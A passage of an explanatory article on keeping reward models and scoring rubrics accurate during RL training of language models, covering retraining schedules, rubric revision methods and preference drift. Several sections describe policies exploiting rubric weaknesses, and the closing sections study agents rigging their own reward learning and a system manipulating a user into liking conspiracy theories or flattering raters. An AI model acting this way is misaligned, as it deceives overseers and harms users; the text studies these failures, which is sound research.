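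The problem was less severe for another model, Qwen3-0.6B. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 11.6% before reinforcement learning, 15.4% with naive updating and 16.7% with both corrections. This comparison did not include a frozen reward model. In all these experiments, the policy's reward also directly included the result of the automatic check, which limits the damage a bad reward model can do. A policy trained only on a learned reward would not have this protection.

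### Keeping old comparisons

A reward model trained only on the latest outputs can also lose its ability to detect faults the policy has stopped showing. If the robot no longer promises impossible delivery times, those promises disappear from the training data. The reward model may gradually stop penalising them, and the policy can then start making them again.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a smaller student model to imitate GPT-5 Chat using only samples of its text. Their reward model, called a discriminator, learned to score GPT-5 Chat's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. They stored the latest 4,096 comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, and drew half of each discriminator batch from them. The batch size didn't change, and the student still trained only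 on its new answers.

Their theory shows how this steadies the reward. The ideal discriminator's score for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the teacher divided by its probability in the pool of student answers, plus a constant. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. If the pool contains only current answers, A scores higher than B by log 16, about 2.8. If older versions of the student gave each answer half the time, mixing old and new answers equally reduces the gap to about 2.0. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores shift less with the student's latest change.

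Three judge models evaluated two trained students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of prompts. A student's score was its share of the total points the judge gave to its answer and a reference answer. Keeping old comparisons improved the score in all 24 combinations of student, prompt set and judge. Averaged over the prompt sets, the gain for each student and judge was between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points. In one run of 748 updates with the old comparisons, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times without them.

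These gains are small but consistent, and the method adds almost no overhead. The case for keeping old comparisons may be even stronger when they come from people. In Ma and colleagues' method, the ideal score depends on the current student, so old answers introduce some bias. But a customer's choice between two messages last month is still valid evidence after the policy changes, unless the customer's preferences have changed too.

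### Reweighting the labels a team already has

Instead of collecting labels, a team can change how much each existing comparison counts. Ackermann and colleagues weight a comparison by how much likelier the current policy is than the original one to produce its two answers:

weight = (new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original policy to write response A and twice as likely to write response B, the comparison between A and B counts six times. With enough data, the reward model fitted to these weighted comparisons approaches the best available one for the current policy. The team has to know how likely the original policy was to write each response, so it can't use comparisons from unknown sources.

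The weights can become extreme for long texts. If every word in two 50-word answers is 5% more likely than before, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, and the part due to random sampling is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight were ten times higher, the team would need 100 times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

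Reweighting also can't make up for missing comparisons. If the robot's early messages never exceed 60 words, a fit weighted toward the longest ones still adds about 0.006 to the reward per word. This is half the original figure, but it pushes the policy in the wrong direction once its messages exceed 80 words.

Ackermann and colleagues trained each policy in two or three stages and refitted the reward model between stages. They used a large reward model in place of people. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with a frozen reward model and 73.6% with two refits, averaged over three runs. The improvement was larger for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, from 64.9% to 79.8%, but this was a single run with a different training algorithm. On a chatbot task, the two models tested improved by only about three or four points.

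It isn't clear how much of this comes from the weights. To keep them from becoming extreme, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed two other things at each refit. They reset the value network and the optimiser, and they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. Single runs of each version on the summarisation task gave these results:

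| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 59.6% |
| Frozen, with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| Frozen, with KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Changing the reference for the KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Refitting the reward model once adds about one point, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Even when the reward model is refit twice, the new reference accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. The table also doesn't include an unweighted refit, which might help by replacing the errors the policy has learned to exploit with different ones.

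Refitting the reward model more often made the results worse. The policy did better with 100,000 training samples between refits than with 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network, which is reset at each refit, is inaccurate for a while afterward, so frequent refits give it too little time to recover.

### Choosing when to retrain

| Choice | Label cost | Effect on stability | Sign that it is failing |
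|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reward model | None after the first fit | The reward stays fixed | Scores rise while people's ratings of new outputs level off or fall |
| Retrain in rounds on human labels | New comparisons every round | One sudden change per round, then a fixed reward | Old faults return, or the policy swings between opposite faults |
| Retrain in rounds on assumed labels | None | One sudden change per round, then a fixed reward | The new model prefers the latest outputs but people don't |
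| Update continually | A label for some outputs at every step | The reward keeps changing, and lopsided labels can ruin it | Accuracy on new outputs swings or falls towards chance |
| Reweight old labels | None, but the original probabilities are needed | One sudden change per refit | A few comparisons dominate the fit, or accuracy on new outputs doesn't recover |

Updating continually also takes computing time. Wang and colleagues' complete method, which includes scoring critiques, increased the time per training step from 156 to 196 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 655 to 766 seconds for one with 32 billion. The smaller model would have needed 289 seconds per step if some of the work had not run in parallel.

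To decide whether a frozen reward model needs retraining, a team can regularly ask people to compare a small sample of the current policy's outputs. Suppose the reward model agreed with people on 75% of 200 early comparisons and agrees on 65% of 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the 10-point fall is probably real. But it may have happened because the newer outputs are closer in quality and harder to compare. The team should have two people judge each pair and check whether their agreement has also fallen. If people still agree with each other as often as before, the reward model has probably become less accurate.

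Nearly all these experiments used small policies, mostly with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and usually used programs in place of people. The basic problem should also occur in larger models, because the argument about changing outputs doesn't depend on size. The size of the effects is much harder to predict, because a larger reward model can represent preferences more accurately, but a more capable policy can also find errors that a small one would never reach. The collapse under naive updating should be interpreted with particular caution, because the Llama model in that test solved only about 8% of its training problems, which made its labels unusually lopsided. However, a policy that solves nearly everything would create the same problem, with labels lopsided in the other direction.

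Retraining in rounds is the most practical default for a large model trained on human preferences, since people can't label outputs at every training step. The team should pool comparisons from all rounds if people's preferences haven't changed, and keep the original policy as a possible starting point. Continual updating suits tasks with automatic checks, provided the team balances the labels. Reweighting is worth trying when new labels are unavailable, but the team should first test whether moving the reference for the KL penalty gives most of the benefit. A short run may need none of these methods if the reward model's scores still match people's preferences on the final policy's outputs.

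## Revising written scoring criteria during training

A team can revise a rubric by editing a sentence, without collecting new comparisons or retraining a reward model. But even a small edit can change which outputs score best, and some systems let a language model make several edits at every training step.

### From criteria to a number

The robot's rubric for customer messages adds 2 points for a correct arrival time and 1 for the right entrance, and subtracts 2 for a promise the robot can't keep, so a good message scores 3.

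*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge give half marks and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, so a perfect answer always scores 1. Chen and colleagues show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score. This takes fewer calls to the judge, but the weights then only guide the score.

Suppose the policy has become good enough that all four of its messages to a customer give the right time and entrance and promise nothing impossible. They all score 3, so the rubric no longer shows which is best. The operator adds two points for explaining what happens to the parcel if nobody is in, which only messages A and B do:

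| Message | Old total | New total | Old share of maximum | New share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |

With the new criterion, the messages no longer all get the same score, but the scale also changes. For the same messages, the average total rises from 3 to 4, while the average share of the maximum falls from 1 to 0.8. A sudden change in the training reward at a revision is therefore not evidence that the policy has become better or worse.

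### What relative scoring removes

Teams that revise rubrics often train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The policy learns to produce more outputs like those with positive advantages. Under the old rubric, all four messages have an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. Under the new one, A and B get +1 and C and D get −1, whether the program uses totals or shares. Adding the same amount to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A learner that uses value estimates would have to relearn them after such a shift.

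If the new rubric ranks messages differently, their advantages still change. Suppose message E gives only the right time, while message F gives the right entrance and explains what happens if nobody is in. The old rubric scores them 2 and 1, and the new one scores them 2 and 3. In a group of two, their advantages switch from +1 and −1 to −1 and +1, so the policy now learns to write more like F.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that once the outputs all score the same on the old criteria, a new criterion determines the whole update, even if its weight is small. If the new criterion were worth 0.1 points instead of two, A and B would score 3.1 and still get an advantage of +1.

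### Adding criteria to a fixed base

DR Tulu is a language model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Its rubrics change as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write criteria that stay in force throughout.
2. At each training step, the policy writes several answers. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds criteria for strengths that the rubric misses and for faults such as copying sources word for word.
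3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers.
4. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top ones, up to a fixed number.

This ranking can discard useful criteria. With eight answers, a criterion that four of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one for a fault found in only one answer has a standard deviation of 0.33. The ranking can therefore drop a criterion for a rare but serious fault and keep one for a common difference in style. The program also deletes the penalty for a fault once no answer shows it, so the fault can return, as it can with a reward model trained only on the latest outputs. A penalty that must last therefore needs to be one of the permanent criteria.

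Shao and colleagues found that training without the added criteria lowered average performance on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The choice of initial rubric mattered about as much. In 500-step runs with fixed rubrics, criteria based on web searches averaged 56.7 points on four benchmarks, while one general rubric used for every question averaged 54.8.

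*Online rubric elicitation* also derives criteria from the policy's outputs. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), o3-mini extracts them from eight pairwise comparisons. The paper's curves show that policies trained this way did better than those trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall rating. The evaluation rubric was fixed and contained none of the extracted criteria, so changing the training rubric could not by itself raise a policy's score.

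Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, train the policy to write the new criteria itself. For each question, it writes eight answers and then four candidate sets of criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant, and a frozen grader, GPT-OSS-120B, applies the rest. The policy earns more for criteria that pass this check, separate the answers and rank them much as the other candidate sets do. The set that agrees best with the others supplies criteria for a store of up to ten per question. Each answer then receives

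reward = base score + ½ × stored-criteria score + ½ × new-criteria score − length penalty

The base score comes from criteria that never change, and all three scores lie between −1 and 1. The table gives averages over five benchmarks and three training runs:

| Rubric | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Revised by a separate, untrained writer | 53.19 | 59.07 |
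| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Revisions by an untrained rubric writer the same size as the policy added almost nothing. Training the writer matters. When Guan and colleagues stopped training the policy on its rubric-writing rewards, scores on two medical benchmarks fell by 3.55 and 3.82 points.

Shao and colleagues seem to have had more success with an untrained rubric writer. When Qwen3-8B replaced both GPT models as rubric writer and judge, DR Tulu still gained 4.4 points over its score before reinforcement learning, compared to 5.7 with the GPT models. But they didn't test a fixed rubric with the same judge, so the gain may have come from training with a rubric rather than from revising it.

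### Letting the whole rubric change

The similarly named *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has no permanent criteria in the policy's reward. The policy and the rubric writer share one language model, but each has its own small set of add-on weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

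The writer's own reward has four parts:

- how widely its rubric spreads the scores;
- how varied the criteria are;
- how closely the rubric resembles one prepared before training;
- how much the answers improve, judged by the prepared rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one.

The prepared rubric therefore affects the policy only through the writer. Ding and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed both fixed and revised rubrics. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the policy in both training and evaluation. If the policy learned to produce responses that this model scores highly, its evaluation scores would rise even if doctors saw no improvement in its medical answers.

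RACE, Chen and colleagues' method for revising rubrics when scores stop varying, also lets the whole rubric change but keeps the judge frozen. To see why the timing of rubric revisions might matter, Chen and colleagues first alternated between training answers and training rubrics on a fixed schedule, and checked 100 prompts at intervals. The share of prompts whose answers all received the same score was 32% at step 200, 27–29% from steps 400 to 800, and 44% at step 1,000.

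Identical scores can mean that the answers are nearly the same, in which case a new rubric wouldn't help, or that the rubric misses real differences. RACE therefore measures how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. If they are nearly the same, it leaves them out of training. If they vary but their scores barely do, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as practice for the rubric writer, whose reward is

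new score gap / max(old score gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

The new gap is positive if both rubrics score the same answer higher. If the old gap was 0.1, a new gap of 0.1 earns the full reward of 1, and a new gap of −0.1 earns −1. The formula therefore rewards the writer for keeping the old order, even if the old rubric scored the worse answer higher. If the answers tied under the old rubric, a tie-breaking rule decides which one the new rubric should score higher, so that training signal is arbitrary.

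In practice, the writer still improved. Chen and colleagues report that, on two benchmarks, its rubrics distinguished good answers from bad ones better than those trained on the fixed schedule. The gain described earlier was also measured against a fixed schedule of revisions, so it doesn't show how much RACE improves on a rubric that never changes.

### Anchors, a cap and a rule against drastic changes

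Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, give the model that revises the rubric a record of past revisions. At each step, GPT-OSS-120B scores the policy's outputs and writes a report on each one. GPT-5.1 summarises the reports, looks up related summaries and edits from earlier in training, and revises the rubric. Its instructions set three limits:

- It can't change the anchor criteria, such as a point for a correct final answer.
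- The positive weights must add up to no more than 5, and the negative weights to no less than −5.
- If the policy is learning well and not exploiting the rubric, it should make minor changes or none, because drastic ones could destabilise training.

GPT-5.1 fixes weaknesses in the rubric that the policy is exploiting and raises the standard when the rubric has become too easy. For example, one prompt asked for exactly three bullet points, each under eight words, on why public-key cryptography matters. The policy had learned the format but wrote vague points about safety. GPT-5.1 cut the format criterion from 1 point to 0.25 and added two criteria, worth 0.75 each, for naming specific functions and including more information. The maximum score rose from 3.25 to 4, but the vague answer, which had met every old criterion, would now score only about 1.75.

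The record can also prevent repeated mistakes. When the policy refused to tell a patient whether to double a dose after missing one, GPT-5.1 could see from the record that an earlier penalty for all refusals had led to overly direct answers to dangerous questions. It therefore penalised a refusal only if the question was clearly harmless and the refusal gave the patient no next step. Over three runs, access to past records cut the number of edits reversed within eight steps from 118 to 75.

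Wu and colleagues compared four ways of using rubrics shared across all prompts, with the same starting model and amount of training. Averaging their results over seven benchmarks gives:

| Rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Initial rubric, never revised | 53.1 |
| Revised without past records | 53.2 |
| Final rubric from an AMARIS run, frozen from the start | 54.5 |
| Revised throughout with past records | 54.8 |

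Freezing the final rubric and training again from the start gave about 86% of the full gain, so most of the benefit came from having a better rubric rather than from changing it during training. The remaining 0.2 points could be chance, because the researchers' error estimates cover repeated tests of one trained policy, not repeated training runs. A team with enough compute for two runs could revise the rubric freely in the first, then freeze the result for the second. However, the analysis and revision in the first run take about 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over 400 steps.

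The limits were only partly effective. In one published example, the positive weights added up to 6.5 before a revision and 5.7 after it, both above the limit of 5. The rule against drastic changes only modestly reduced the number of edits. Across 1,200 steps, GPT-5.1 made about 2.5 edits per step when it had chosen to keep the rubric stable, compared with 3.2 at other steps, though the edits at the stable steps may have been smaller. A team that needs a firm limit should enforce it in code.

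### How much of the reward can change

| Design | Who revises, and when | What stays fixed | What can change | Gain over a fixed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1, at every step | Initial criteria for each question | A limited number of added criteria | Up to 2 points |
| Online elicitation | o3-mini, after comparing outputs | The evaluation rubric | Criteria drawn from the comparisons | Positive, shown as curves |
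| EvoRubrics | A jointly trained writer, at every step | The prepared rubric that guides the writer | Every criterion that scores the policy | Positive on the reported benchmarks |
| EvoRubric | The policy, each time it trains on a question | Base criteria, validity checker and grader | Half of the score's range, before the length penalty | 3.4 points (8 billion parameters), 2.1 (14 billion) |
| AMARIS | GPT-5.1, at every step by default | Anchor criteria | All other criteria, within a cap on total weights | 1.7 points |
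| RACE | The policy, when high scores stop varying | The judge | The whole rubric | Not isolated: 1.7 points over a fixed revision schedule |

The gains come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't show which design is best. It is also unclear how much protection the fixed criteria provide, because their share of the points can be misleading. In EvoRubric, the base criteria control half of the score's range. But if all eight answers meet every base criterion, their base scores are the same, so only the changing criteria and the length penalty affect the update.

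Revised criteria can also outweigh an anchor that still separates the outputs. Suppose the robot's rubric keeps its two-point penalty for impossible promises, but a revision adds three points for reassuring the customer. A message that reassures the customer with an impossible promise would then score one point more than a message that does neither. Something similar could happen in the AMARIS example that exceeded the cap. After the revision, a correct chemical equation earned 1 point and a single, complete answer block earned 3.5, so a wrong equation in such a block could score higher than a correct one without a block.

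To prevent this, a team could keep the total range of the changing criteria no larger than the penalty for breaking an anchor, for example 1.9 points when the penalty is two. It could also award points for the changing criteria only to outputs that satisfy the anchors. Either rule makes the anchors much harder to outweigh, but it also makes a badly written anchor harder to correct. If the judge wrongly treats cautious estimates as impossible promises, the policy will learn to avoid such estimates for the rest of the run.

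### Whether fixed anchors help

None of these studies directly tests whether anchors help. Shao and colleagues removed the changing criteria and kept the permanent ones, which shows that the changing criteria helped but not that the permanent ones did. In their main ablations, Guan and colleagues removed the validity check, the store, the agreement reward, the reward for separating answers and the training of the writer, but always kept the base criteria. Wu and colleagues varied the past records, the models and the time between revisions, but never let GPT-5.1 edit the anchors. Their claim that anchors make training more stable comes from the instructions they gave the model, not from an experiment.

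Ding and colleagues come closest to testing what happens without a fixed reference. In one version of EvoRubrics, they removed the prepared rubric and rewarded the writer when revised answers scored higher under the writer's own rubric. They still report meaningful gains, so a prepared rubric may not be essential. But this version changed two parts of the writer's reward at once, and the evaluation used the same judge as training, so the evaluation could have missed a drift towards that judge's preferences.

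The other evaluations are more independent. Guan and colleagues used a Claude model to evaluate policies that a GPT-OSS model had graded during training. Some of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks have known answers or requirements that a program can check. On two of these, GPQA-Diamond and IFBench, AMARIS gained 2.3 and 1.1 points over its fixed initial rubric. Their evidence that the rubrics themselves improved is weaker because the judge, GPT-5.4, is from the same model family as GPT-5.1, which wrote the rubrics.

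A direct test would be to run AMARIS twice with the same settings, allowing GPT-5.1 to edit the anchors in only one run, and to repeat the pair with several random seeds. People or an unrelated judge would then compare the policies using criteria that neither run had used in training. Until someone does this, the best reason to keep anchors is that a permanent criterion still applies if a fault returns, whereas programs such as DR Tulu's delete penalties for faults that have disappeared.

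## When people change their minds, or the learner influences the revision

A permanent criterion guards against old faults, but both it and old comparisons can hold a learner to something people no longer want. Before a team revises a reward to match new preferences, it needs to know whether people have really changed their minds and whether the learner helped cause the change.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

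Suppose 70% of raters preferred the robot's faster deliveries in January and only 50% do in July. This could happen without anyone changing their mind. If regular customers choose speed 80% of the time and new customers 40%, the same fall occurs when regulars drop from three-quarters of the panel to one-quarter. The operator can rule out this explanation by asking the same people the same questions both times.

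People don't always give the same answer when they are asked the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same question changed about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

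Asking each question twice per session makes it possible to separate noise from change. Suppose a rater picks the faster delivery with probability p in January and q in July, and each answer is independent. Two January answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two July answers with probability 2q(1 − q). A January answer differs from a July answer with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two figures from the third leaves exactly

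(p − q)²

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the rater contradicts themselves 30% of the time within a session, on average, and 66% of the time between sessions. The difference, 0.36, is (p − q)². It is zero for a rater who is inconsistent but hasn't changed their mind. But if raters remember their earlier answers within a session, they will look more consistent than they are, and the method will show a change that didn't happen. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the questions and the layout of the patients to make this less likely.

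They also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. An AI model's predictions were wrong 5–16% more often for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for stable people.

Even a real shift in answers may not reflect a change in values. Some participants came to use fewer facts about the patients, which might reflect a clearer view of what matters or just fatigue. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but that it can't tell them apart from choices alone. The operator would have to ask raters for their reasons and give them a chance to reconsider.

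Excluding "bad" raters isn't a good substitute, because any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent each rater was in a dataset of judgements about harm, and found a continuous range rather than separate groups of reliable and unreliable people.

Raters can also change how they use a scale. A rater might give the same delivery seven points on Monday and five on Friday, yet rank a set of deliveries in the same order on both days. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with this by comparing only scores that a person gave within the same five seconds, and it ignores score differences smaller than 5% of the range. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in raters' labels separately from ordinary noise and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits.

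Finally, people may change their judgement after learning how things turned out. A customer may like a message that promises delivery by noon, then dislike it at one o'clock when the parcel still hasn't come. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that judgements collected immediately can mislead when the consequences come later. The customer wanted a reliable promise all along, so a revision based on the later judgement corrects the proxy without changing the goal.

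### What old comparisons are still worth

If people's preferences have changed, a team can give older comparisons less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model straight from comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, let

h = τ × [log(new/old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new/old probability of the rejected answer)]

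where "old" refers to a fixed reference model and τ sets the scale. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^−h), so it makes preferred answers relatively more likely. The time-weighted version minimises

sum of ρ^(T − t − 1) × [−log σ(h)]

where T is the present time step, t is the step at which someone made the comparison, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. (The paper writes γ for ρ, but here γ discounts future rewards.)

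Suppose customers compare the same two messages once a week for 100 weeks, choosing the long one for the first 80 weeks and the short one for the last 20. With equal weights, the short message gets 20% of the total weight. With ρ = 0.95, the latest comparison has a weight of 1, the last one in favour of the long message has 0.36, and the oldest has 0.006. The weights add up to 12.8 for the short message and 19.9 overall, so the short message gets 65%. The model now favours the short message, but less strongly than customers do, since they have chosen it every time in the last 20 weeks.

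Discounting also throws away information if nothing has changed. With ρ = 0.95, the 100 comparisons are worth about as much statistically as 39 with equal weights. The paper's theory suggests

ρ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where d is the number of features that determine preferences and B is the total distance that people's feature weights move. In one of its simulations, d is 8, T is about 100 and B is about 3.1, which gives 0.94. In practice the choice mattered little there, since values from 0.5 to 0.9 ended with similar accuracy. The theory also shows how expensive drift is. For a given amount of it, halving the bound on the lost reward takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for the usual methods when preferences are fixed.

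In tests with a 7-billion-parameter language model, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the time-weighted method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. It also did better when preferences changed gradually, and about as well when they didn't change. But the researchers simulated all this drift, and in some tests they used the known date of the switch to choose ρ, so that comparisons from that date got a weight of about 1% or less. A team that knows the date that precisely could drop the earlier comparisons on the questions that changed.

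People rarely change their minds about everything. A customer who now wants shorter messages still wants the right arrival time, but discounting feedback by age weakens the evidence for both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a program that forgets more selectively. It chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user, predicts the user's rating, and tracks its uncertainty about each feature of the answers. Each rating normally reduces that uncertainty. If a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the program raises the uncertainty for only the features involved, by an amount proportional to the squared error. Suppose the squared uncertainty is 0.01 for both length and accuracy, and the program misjudges a rating by 0.6 because of length. With an injection rate of 1, the value for length rises to 0.37 and the value for accuracy stays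 at 0.01. The program then experiments with length but not accuracy.

On ratings from 1,500 people with simulated drift, this method did 3–10 points better than discounting everything or keeping only recent data. However, the trigger fired in about 40% of interactions, so it must often respond to ordinary noise. That is acceptable when it only leads to a little extra exploration, but the trigger would be a poor rule for deciding that people's goals have changed.

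A team may also want the revised policy to keep behaviour that people have already approved. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes continual alignment as fitting current preferences while penalising departures from earlier approved policies. This is sensible if only some preferences have changed, but the penalty has to exempt behaviour that people no longer want.

### Adapting from a few examples

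A team could avoid retraining the reward model by giving it a few recent choices each time it scores something. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that takes a person's comparisons as input and predicts their next choice. Its weights stay the same, so adapting it to a new person or a changed preference only requires new examples.

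They prove that a simple version of this network can't always succeed if it sees only which option people chose. Suppose two options differ by one unit of a feature that the person values at θ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if choosing the better option counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1, the average choice is tanh(θ/2). This is 0.46 for θ = 1 but only 0.96 for θ = 4, because the average can't exceed 1. The network multiplies the average of its examples by a fixed number. If that number gives the right estimate for θ = 1, the network estimates θ = 4 as only 2.1.

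With two features, this can reverse a prediction. Suppose a customer values speed at 4 and politeness at 1. A message that is one unit better on speed and three units worse on politeness is worth 4 − 3 = 1 more to them than the alternative. The network computes 2.1 − 3 = −0.9 and predicts the wrong choice, however many examples it is trained on.

Response times provide the missing information about strength, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model of decisions in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold in either direction. In this model,

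reward gap = average choice / (2 × average response time)

| Reward gap | Average choice | Average time | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 4 |

Because the ratio is proportional to the gap, a fixed multiplier now works for everyone. But this requires averaging over many people with the same preferences, because a single response time is very noisy.

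Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of choices it predicted correctly, using 16 examples per person for the food choices:

| Test | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, familiar preferences | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Simulated people, unfamiliar preferences | 69.4 | 87.5 |
| Real food choices, familiar people | 67.5 | 71.0 |
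| Real food choices, unfamiliar people | 63.1 | 70.5 |

The simulated people followed the same decision model that the method assumes, so the food choices are the better test, although only 42 people took part.

The proof covers only a single layer that decodes an average with a fixed linear map, so it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's introduction that even expressive transformers cannot adapt from choices alone. In the example, a network that could invert the curve would work out from 0.96 that θ = 4. Response times may still be useful when examples are scarce. For long texts, though, they partly measure reading time, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can be hard to collect. Even if the reward model adapts this way, the policy must still relearn because its reward changes.

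### When the learner can choose its own reward

These methods assume that people's answers don't depend on how the learner gets them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study what happens when an agent learns its reward while maximising it.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. Banking is worth 10 if the parent answers "banker", and medicine is worth 1 if the parent answers "doctor". If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking isn't really learning, because the child gets the easier goal by choosing whom to ask.

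Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. To define this, they take the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward depends only on facts about the world:

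P(reward | what the agent has seen) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward | world) × P(world | what the agent has seen)

If a learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about the right reward, but not what the right reward is. For example, a child might choose a career by asking one parent. If the parents always agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either of two answers, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either gives a 50% chance of "banker". The child can still influence the result, because when the parents would disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks.

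An unriggable process can still produce very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because it can then earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

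A riggable process can lead to choices that are worse under every possible reward. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more under both the banker's reward and the doctor's.

An agent may also avoid learning which reward is correct. In a small simulated version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the agent gave each reward equal weight until it asked. It calculated an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 for going straight for the banker's money, so it learned never to ask. Under the correct reward, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

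Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, such as staying switched off. The agent can still change what people actually say, but this doesn't affect its reward. This removed the problem in the simulation. In practice, someone has to estimate what people would have said, and the definition excludes anything people sensibly learn from working with the agent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This applies to most revisions a training team makes, so the team can limit the learner's influence but probably can't eliminate it.

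### Whose preferences should count

People who use an AI system may change their minds because of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But doing so turns him into someone who likes them, and the system gains 100 points each time after that. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and scores each step by Bob's reaction at the time will therefore convert him, even though he would have wanted it never to show him conspiracy theories. Once converted, he wants it always to show them.

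They compare eight ways to decide which version of a person should judge each step:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so allows even more influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind, or make the later person miserable |
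| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
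| Privileged reward | One version that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice, and it can still reward influence |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

They argue that standard RLHF for language models comes close to optimizing the final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore score well by persuading or flattering the raters.

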